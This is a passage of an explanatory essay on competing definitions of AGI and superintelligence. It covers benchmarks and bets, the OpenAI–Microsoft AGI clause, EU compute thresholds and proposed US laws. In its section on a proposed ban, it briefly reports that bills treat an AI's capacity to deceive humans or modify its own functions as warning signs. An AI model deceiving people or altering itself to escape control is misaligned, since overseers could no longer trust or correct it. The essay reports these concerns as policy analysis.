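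AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had turned it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only the conversion into checkable form is evidence of Astra's own abilities.

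### Ten tasks and a bet

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, Gary Marcus called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus responded to Huang's announcement within hours, saying it offered "no evidence and no definitions".

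Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had chosen for a bet at the end of 2024. They treated success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system was general. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, mastering the basics of a new video game within hours, writing long programs without bugs and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify. They also include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. At Astra's launch Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, as quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

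That may already have been too pessimistic. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of translation that one of the tasks requires, and its results on ARC Prize's games are relevant to the task about video games. Neither result fully meets the conditions of the bet, because the tasks require an AI to handle arbitrary proofs and almost any new game.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The requirement to complete eight of the ten tasks supports his first point, because three of them call for work at the level of a major prize. Anyone who cannot produce such work can complete at most seven, so nearly all of humanity would fail. The test is still reasonable, because a machine that passed would be extraordinarily capable and broad, and hardly anyone would dispute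 the result. But a machine that failed might still be as general as a typical person. The accusation about goalposts is weaker, since Marcus and Brundage fixed the list almost two years before Astra came out, though in the meantime Marcus had also put his name to the ten-ability definition, which sets a different standard.

### One claim, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several definitions to a single claim of arrival. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, wrote the claim to represent a common argument from the years 2023 to 2025: generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdicts were:

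- Performance: the claim can pass, provided that the chosen tasks are broad enough.
- Economic effect: undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labour.
- Google DeepMind's levels: the systems were only Emerging.
- The ten abilities: not AGI, because of gaps such as memory.
- Efficient learning: not AGI, because of the low scores in the 2025 ARC competition.
- Refusal to define: some critics think that no definition of AGI can be free of values, so they decline to give a yes or no.

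Aguilera Briones traces the disagreement to the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require a machine to match such a person across all ten abilities. The claim requires only that a machine outperform such a person at many tasks, and whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. It therefore sounds as demanding as the ten-ability test but requires much less.

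A defender could reply that the stricter definitions are unreasonable, since a machine that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do has passed any test of practical importance. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another, but it adds no evidence about the machines. Anyone who makes it should say openly which definition they prefer and what they stand to gain from it.

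The study is a worked example. Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring, and says that nobody has yet checked whether other people would reach the same results. The scoring may also favour some families. Besides giving verdicts, Aguilera Briones marked each definition on five criteria, such as how precisely it names its comparison group. The performance definition got the lowest mark on four of the five, but it was Aguilera Briones's own composite, whereas the other families were represented by published definitions. A published argument of the same type, such as the one by Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, sets out its evidence in more detail and might have scored better.

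The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. Someone repeating the exercise with Astra would have to reconsider the verdict on efficient learning, because the model has done so well at ARC Prize's games. The verdict based on ten abilities would need new scores, especially for memory, and the economic verdict would still depend on evidence from workplaces.

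## Definitions in contracts and law

Researchers can leave their disagreements about AGI unresolved, but a company that owes another company money until AGI arrives needs a definition that gives a yes-or-no answer, and someone with the authority to apply it. So does a regulator who has to decide whether a developer has broken the law.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had such a definition in their contracts for almost seven years. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), traces its changes through the companies' announcements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by economically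 valuable work, and OpenAI later explained on its website that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI.

The contract let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights using a definition that could be read in several ways. OpenAI's board could have counted occupations instead of hours, or compared AI with average workers instead of experts, to reach whichever answer suited OpenAI. Microsoft could have gone to court, where a judge would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

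A 2023 agreement seems to have replaced this judgement with a sum of money. As Willison recounts, The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The figure came from the limit on investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. It made commercial sense, because Microsoft would keep its access until the technology could generate everything Microsoft was owed. But it is a strange definition of AGI, because a product can earn that much without being intelligent, as Apple's iPhone has.

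The threshold also required judgement. OpenAI's systems needed only the ability to generate the profits, so someone would have had to predict them, and the prediction would have depended on prices, rivals and the cost of chips. Wired reported in 2025 that OpenAI's board would make this judgement and that it needed Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold.

In October 2025 the two companies brought in outsiders. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Less now depended on the panel's answer, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if OpenAI built AGI in the meantime. Three things still hung on it:

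- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other developers through its cloud service, lasted until AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft lasted until the panel verified AGI.

The last of these could have been worth a great deal of money. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year, for example, each year's delay in the panel's verdict would have cost OpenAI another $5 billion. A panel is fairer than letting either company decide, but its members would have faced the same choice of definition as everyone else. Chen and colleagues could have accepted a model as AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues put far short of it. The companies did not publish the definition that the panel was to use, so when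 they said in a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", outsiders could not tell what the definition was.

Two months later the companies stopped trying to settle the question. Under the terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, published on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is unchanged, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's reading.

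| Version | What it measured | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Performance at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement |
| October 2025 | An unpublished definition | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| April 2026 | Dates and a cap on payments | Nobody needs to |

If the October terms had still been in force in September, Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" would have raised the question of whether OpenAI was about to declare AGI and stop paying. The April terms avoid that dispute but abandon OpenAI's original purpose for the clause, which was to keep a hugely important technology out of an investor's hands. If OpenAI builds a machine next year that outperforms everyone at everything, Microsoft will have a licence to it until the end of 2032.

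### General-purpose AI in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models and doesn't use the term AGI. It defines them as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Their developers have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The definition requires competence but not a mind or autonomy, and a model far below human level can meet it.

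Lawmakers did not specify how much generality is "significant" or how many tasks make a "wide range". The European Commission, which enforces these rules, set a threshold in its guidelines of July 2025. It treats a model as general-purpose if the model can generate text, speech, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it. The Commission chose this figure because training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large amount of data takes roughly that many calculations.

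A common rule of thumb shows how the threshold works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Training a model with a billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²² calculations, just below the threshold of 10²³. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³, which is above the threshold, though few users would notice a difference between the two models.

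The AI Act itself sets a second threshold at 10²⁵ calculations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The underlying legal test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Models are therefore compared with other models instead of people, and the standard rises whenever someone releases a more capable one.

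Compute is a reasonable indicator because broad ability has mostly come from training large models on a lot of data. A developer can also estimate it while planning a model, long before anyone can test what the model does. But the law is about what a model can do, which compute doesn't measure directly. One of the Commission's examples is a model that only transcribes speech. Even if its developer used 10²⁴ calculations to train it, ten times the threshold, it would still only perform that task.

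The opposite mistake is more worrying, because a model can be very capable with little training compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model as good as one that took 10²⁵ calculations will need fewer than 10²³ after seven years. A developer can also train a small model to copy the answers of a large one. Training compute also doesn't account for changes made after training. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one piece of connecting software than with another, although its training compute was the same.

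The Commission can correct for some of this because neither number is final. A developer above the first line can show that its model is narrow, and one above the second can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the second line as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users. It can change both numbers without a new law. This leaves developers near a threshold uncertain of their position, but it makes the Act harder to evade than a fixed number alone would.

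### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that changed the government's name for artificial intelligence but not its definition. The order requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the change applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

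Trump had tried out the idea a week earlier at the United Nations, where he said the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and the order cites no other consultation.

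The order defines Super Intelligence by using the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, at section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That definition covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. It is very broad, so the executive branch's term now probably includes a shop's program that learns from past sales how many umbrellas to order when rain is forecast, a bank's credit-scoring model, and the software that suggests films on a streaming service. A machine that could pursue only goals of its own might not qualify, because its objectives would not be "human-defined".

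Nick Bostrom and most later writers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. The order's term has no threshold, no comparison group and no requirement of breadth. Some experts call it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Its supporters can fairly answer that people often rename things and that "artificial intelligence" was never a precise description either, but "superintelligence" already had a meaning that people were using to discuss an urgent question.

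California rejected the new name a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order under which state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), is subtitled "Signs executive order declaring the obvious". A company that works for both governments will read "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in Californian ones, and will have to check whether the two terms mean the same thing. In its alert, Wiley warns of similar mismatches with international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

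Federal agencies use both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that a department cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. On 6 December, Giella found that the department's page on Pax Silica, an agreement about supply chains, called it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions.

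The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI and to say whether it should replace the definition of AI. That period ended on 28 November. Eight days later, Giella still gave the old definition, and there was no public sign of a new one. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately. Congress would have to pass any new definition, and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, expects Congress to reserve "super intelligence" for the most advanced language models that are close to that "high bar" or have reached it.

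### What Congress might ban

While the executive branch was applying the word to everything, some members of Congress were trying to ban the thing it used to mean. On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two ways for a system to qualify:

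- Its mental abilities "match or exceed" those of humans in "a broad range" of areas, or someone could easily modify it until they did.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Because the wording includes "match", a machine exactly as capable as a person would be an illegal superintelligence, though most writers would call it human-level AI. The summary doesn't specify which humans it means, and "a broad range" is less than "most". If Chen and colleagues are right that language models already do almost everything people can do mentally, then several companies are already selling superintelligence by this definition.

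The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September may be narrower. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill's target as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could destroy or disempower humanity, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". Developers would need to know which version applies, since some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

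The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. These capacities are easier to test for than "human cognition", but they can cover too many systems. GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, usually passed for human in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, which surely shows a capacity to deceive. Unless the bill defines deception more narrowly, GPT-4.5 had one of the precursor characteristics.

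The earlier *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also defines artificial superintelligence by a list, but a system must meet every item or be easy to modify so that it does. It must work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments while pursuing broad objectives, and match or exceed people across most domains or tasks. An unofficial summary, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, adds that the system must have the potential to modify itself to get around human control.

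| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Anything that federal law defines as AI | Agencies use the new name |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Long autonomous operation, human performance in most domains and other listed traits, all together | The government tests how close systems are and proposes responses |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Human performance across a broad range, or the ability to disempower humanity | A permanent ban |

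Whether a definition joins its conditions with "and" or "or" can change which systems it covers. The program from an earlier section that answers any scientific question better than the best expert, but never acts, could easily count as superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's definition. It would not count under Hawley and Blumenthal's unless someone could easily turn it into an agent, which someone probably could. A system that could only break into computers, but did it well enough to bring down a government, would meet Sanders and Casar's second condition but not Hawley and Blumenthal's requirement of breadth. Hawley and Blumenthal's stricter definition suits a law that asks officials to watch for a future machine. It would be risky in a ban, because a developer could avoid the ban by leaving out a single trait.

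### Why drafters use numbers, dates and lists

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers of "advanced" AI systems to take part in government testing and, on request, hand over code, training data and the trained model, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. It identifies advanced systems by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, so nobody's duties depend on its definition of superintelligence. The phrase "human-level capabilities" appears in the U.S. Senate's text only in a nonbinding opening statement of Congress's views.

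One reason to write laws this way is that people need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. A developer can calculate how much compute a model will need before training it, but may not find out whether it is human-level until afterwards, and could by then have committed a crime. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand. Compute limits are also easier to enforce, because inspectors can check chips, electricity bills and computer logs, whereas a dispute about human-level ability would bring expert witnesses for both sides.

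Some drafters go further and regulate visible objects. An earlier proposal by Sanders, described in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), would ban the construction of new AI data centres. Inspectors can find a building more easily than they can detect a model's abilities. But a rule about buildings affects harmless and dangerous models alike if they run in the same place, and it does not stop developers from training better models in existing data centres.

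The federal government also plans to test ability directly. A US order of June 2026 tells officials to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as "frontier" models, and the National Security Agency will apply it, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail, but it also prevents them from grading their own models, so the order lets participants ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify. A secret test is workable in a voluntary scheme but would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

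Dates are the clearest criterion, and they suit a contract between two companies that mainly want to know when the payments stop. They are much less useful to a government worried about what a machine can do, because a dangerous model may arrive before the date or long after it. Compute is connected to ability, though the connection weakens as methods improve. A list of abilities is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it leads to more argument about each item. The EU's combination of general wording, a numerical threshold and an official who can depart from the threshold seems better than any of these alone, provided that people trust the official.

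In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe one of the newest American proposals, a draft called the SAFE AI Act. It would let a federal office limit how fast models' capabilities grow or how much developers put into building them, without anyone having to decide whether a model was AGI or superintelligence. To limit the growth of capabilities, the office would still have to measure them, which means deciding which tasks to test and which tools to allow. Limits on what developers put in would be easier to enforce, because compute is easier to measure than intelligence.

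## Why writers use the terms interchangeably, and whether they should stop

Contracts and laws need exact terms, but most other writing about advanced AI uses terms loosely, even within one organisation. OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, discussed the benefits and dangers of "human-level AI". The company's 2018 charter used "AGI" for what seems to be the same goal. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, collects rival definitions of AGI in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026). Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", while that of its head, Demis Hassabis, requires it to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". A machine that matched people at everything except remembering new information could therefore meet the company's definition but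 not Hassabis's.

### How common the habit is

Yampolskiy complained in 2020 that researchers used "AGI" and "human-level AI" as names for the same goal. One of his examples was Wikipedia's definition at the time, which described an AGI as able to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. Some writers merge the terms on purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat "human-level AI", "general AI" and Searle's "strong AI" as one topic in their taxonomy of definitions, because they are studying the history of a single ambition. That is reasonable in a history, although it groups Searle's thesis about minds with tests of performance.

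Writers also use the same term for different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues used the same term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Forecasts made under the two definitions therefore concern different levels of capability. The review concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions.

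Critics often support the charge of confusion by counting definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, for example, cites a collection of more than 70 definitions as a sign of how unstable the term "AGI" is. But that collection, Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), covers definitions of intelligence, not AGI. About half come from psychologists and the rest from AI researchers, dictionaries and other reference works or groups. They range from Edwin Boring's "what is measured by intelligence tests" to Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems".

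Legg and Hutter concluded nearly the opposite from their collection. They thought many of the definitions said the same thing in different words, and that most involved an agent, its success at reaching goals and its ability to adapt. But that summary leaves out some real differences. Ray Kurzweil's definition requires the best use of limited resources, including time, whereas Legg and Hutter's own measure gives its top score to AIXI, which no computer could run.

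The claim that most papers never define generality, even when their argument depends on it, may well be true, but it also has less evidence behind it than its wording suggests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute it to *A call for embodied AI* (2024), which says in its discussion of generalisation that researchers "often rely on vague terms" but doesn't count how many do.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) measured loose terminology in a neighbouring subject, the use of AI in government. In 50 of the 91 papers it examined, or 55%, readers could not tell for certain what type of system had been studied. In 31%, the systems used to motivate the paper did not match the ones studied. For example, a paper might open with chatbots and then examine a formula for ranking benefit claims. The rate had not improved over time. The percentages are approximate because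 the study had too few papers to measure reliably how often a second reader would have classified them the same way, but they suggest that loose terminology is common well beyond arguments about AGI.

### When the goal was far away

For a long time, the differences between the terms mattered little in practice. Toner compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, people could refer to them loosely and still be understood. They could also imagine that AI would advance evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, and would meet all the definitions at about the same time.

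Uneven progress changes this. Suppose one definition requires six of ten abilities and another requires all ten. If machines gain all ten within a year, they meet both definitions at almost the same time. If they gain one every three years, starting in 2020, they meet the first in 2035 and the second in 2047. Toner thinks AI is now inside the cloud, because it has met some people's definitions and is far from meeting others'.

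The early users of "AGI" also cared more about what they opposed than about defining their goal exactly. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term was an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative". In her view, it separated researchers doing meaningful work from those supposedly wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" projects later helped to advance the field. The term could be used this way without a precise definition because people knew what it excluded.

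People confused "most tasks" with "all tasks" because machines that could do either were a long way off. That distance doesn't explain why they also confused performance with having a mind. Searle had already separated the two in 1980, and the difference doesn't depend on how close the machines are. Distance also doesn't explain why people still use the terms interchangeably. Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, describes how everyone now says that AGI isn't a well-specified concept and then discusses when it will arrive.

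### The AI effect

AI's successes have also encouraged writers to use the terms interchangeably. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect, and the historian Pamela McCorduck described it in her book *Machines Who Think*. A popular saying, Tesler's theorem, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but people now consider them ordinary phone features. According to Scientific American, Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, service cars, make jokes and get into fights. Language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but hardly anyone takes the jokes as proof of general intelligence.

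The AI effect produces synonyms because people who still want a thinking machine need a new name for it whenever the old one becomes attached to ordinary software. "Strong AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" have all been names for that machine, so it is easy to assume that the idea of it has stayed the same. Toner points out that ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022. She says that instead of dropping "AGI", people began to talk about "general-purpose" AI as if it were obviously something different.

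People often cite the AI effect to accuse sceptics of changing the test once a machine passes it. The accusation is sometimes fair, but sceptics can also change their minds in response to evidence. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think a machine would need wide-ranging intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, which showed that chess was a worse test than people had thought. One way to tell whether sceptics are learning or evading is to check whether they said in advance what else the machine would have to do, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks.

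The AI effect also cannot account for every change in the terms. Common definitions of AGI no longer require a machine to make coffee or fix cars, which makes AGI easier to reach, whereas the AI effect alone would have made it harder to reach each time machines improved.

### Money and common cause

Vague terms can be useful to the people who use them. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) distinguish innocent uses of a word with several related meanings, where context makes the meaning clear enough, from strategic uses, where speakers benefit from keeping more than one meaning available. Speakers can impress an audience with the everyday sense of a word and retreat to a narrow technical sense when someone objects, a practice the paper calls "glosslighting".

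One of their examples is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", a well-known paper on having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper explicitly leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'". The stronger wording attracts more attention and the weaker wording is there to fall back on, even if no one intends to deceive. "AGI" can be used in the same way. An investor may hear a promise to replace most workers, but if challenged, the company can say it only meant a model with many uses.

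*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) adds that broad promises appeal to many kinds of investors and researchers, and hold up better than narrow ones when results disappoint. A company that promises insulin has failed if it cannot make any, but one that promises AGI can change its product, schedule and definition and still say that it is on course. Researchers who want to understand the brain, automate offices or cure diseases can all join the project without agreeing on its purpose. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told *Scientific American* that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

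Industry critics, among others, suspect that the term persists because it is useful, and the industry is not the only group that benefits. The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn that AI could destroy humanity help sustain the idea of an all-powerful machine as much as its promoters do. That could be true even if the warnings are correct.

The evidence for this explanation is uneven. LaCroix and colleagues say that John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" partly to attract attention and funding for the Dartmouth workshop. The early history of "AGI" suggests otherwise, since the goal did not help Goertzel's reputation when he chose the name. Money may explain why the term spread later, but probably not how it began. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and draws on statements by leading figures in AI, so it can show that their promises are vague but not that more precise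 promises would have raised less money. Vagueness may help to attract investors, but when Microsoft had a great deal of money at stake, its contract with OpenAI replaced a verbal definition with a sum of money, and eventually with dates.

### Can evidence settle the meaning?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts "essentially contested". Competent speakers disagree endlessly about how to apply them, because people use the words to praise things as well as to describe them. Two people may know exactly how a country holds its elections and still disagree about whether it is a true democracy, since each thinks a different feature of democracy matters most.

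*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to AGI. Intelligence is a term of praise, it has many components, and rival groups know that others define it differently. When a team claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. On this view, better models alone will not end the argument.

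Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because it combines description with a judgement about what is desirable. Suppose one machine writes excellent software but cannot tell that someone is upset, while another comforts people well but cannot program. Tests can measure both skills, but people would still have to judge how much each should count towards intelligence.

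The comparison with Gallie's concepts is incomplete. He thought that people in such a dispute had to recognise a shared example of what they were arguing about, and the paper leaves open whether AGI has one. Humans are the obvious candidate, but Yampolskiy, LeCun and Gopnik deny that humans have general intelligence. Many arguments about AGI are also about facts rather than values, such as whether a model can remember last week's instructions. People can also agree on a threshold for a contested idea when they need one, as countries do when they set the age of adulthood at 18 without settling what maturity is.

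The value of the "AGI" label helps explain why it covers so many things. If it were a neutral technical name, researchers who cared about consciousness, learning or paid work could easily have used three different terms. Because the label is desirable, each group has a reason to claim it for the quality it values most.

### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should give up AGI as the field's guiding goal. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

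- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute. One team presented a model's ability to connect objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a political or ethical choice, such as whose work matters, as a technical one.
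- Goal lottery: a goal wins because of money, fashion or luck. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit it.
- Generality debt: developers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for. Nobody can test a product under normal conditions of use if it is supposed to have every use.
- Normalized exclusion: experts in other fields and the people whom the technology will affect have little say in its goals. Even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of the largest companies.

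Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting many specific goals and having a larger group of people choose them. They also consider the reply that AGI needs only a better definition, and they credit Morris and colleagues' levels with avoiding some of the traps. But they doubt that any definition could remove the hopes and fears that people attach to "intelligence" and "general". The name does seem to matter. According to Scientific American, some of the scientists at the Dartmouth workshop preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", a name that would probably have excited investors and film-makers less.

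The traps are real, but most of them don't depend on the term "AGI". Researchers chased benchmark scores and left out other disciplines long before it was popular. Showing that the term makes these problems worse would require comparing research that uses it with similar research that doesn't, and the paper offers examples instead. It also describes privacy and fairness as contested concepts and argues that disagreement about privacy is useful, yet nobody concludes that researchers should stop pursuing fairness because its definition is contested. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that people who study fairness now openly acknowledge their different definitions, whereas people who pursue AGI often talk as if there were only one.

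Defenders of the goal have a stronger reply: aiming at generality has worked. The same models now write software, translate and help to prove theorems, and developers did not have to start again for each task. This is good evidence for building broad systems but weaker evidence for calling the goal AGI, because a company that aimed for a model that does many kinds of office work could have built much the same thing.

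### Is AGI a milestone?

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AGI as a finishing line. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it exploded and changed the world almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of success nor such an immediate effect. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy because companies had to invent products, train workers and reorganise themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

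Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a better definition would solve the problem. People care about AGI because of its supposed effects, but a useful definition has to identify AGI before those effects occur, and a system's abilities are only loosely connected to its effects. A system that could find and run any program on the internet would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess program. It might satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail at many ordinary jobs. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor reject calls for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The government couldn't tell when the project had succeeded or how much more money it needed.

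Their claim that declaring AGI would have no implications for businesses was too strong, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still had an AGI clause at the time. They could fairly reply that the consequences came from the contract, not the technology, and that the companies later removed the clause.

A more general objection is that gradual changes can have useful thresholds. A river rises continuously, but a town can still decide to evacuate when the water reaches four metres, because it knows which houses flood at that level. By contrast, nobody knows what happens to employment or security when a model reaches a particular score on a broad test. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept the need for early warnings of one development, AI that improves itself rapidly, but they point out that a system could be close to this without being AGI, or the reverse.

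### Replacing the word in a forecast

Toner advises writers to name the specific event they think matters. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about unemployment could talk about AI that adapts as well as people do. For AI far beyond today's, she suggests "superintelligence", because she thinks such AI is still distant enough for a vague word to be helpful. The US government has since made "Super Intelligence" its name for all AI, which makes her suggestion less useful.

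Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has proposed a milestone to use in place of AGI. Around the start of 2026, people were arguing about whether Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra thought it didn't, partly because it could not run a profitable vending machine, but she did not find the argument very interesting. Her milestone is a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that, with their chips, robots and power supply, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

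Her forecast therefore amounts to the sentence "There will probably be a self-sufficient AI population by 2036." The claim changes completely with the term:

| "There will probably be ... by 2036" | What the sentence claims |
|---|---|
| AGI, as Chen and colleagues use the term | Something that they think has already happened |
| AI with full marks on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | AI will match a highly proficient adult at mental tasks, though it may have no robots |
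| AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | AI will be better at most paid work, though people may still be essential to the rest |
| Conscious AI | Something that no agreed test could confirm |
| A self-sufficient AI population | AI could run mines, chip factories and power stations with no people left |

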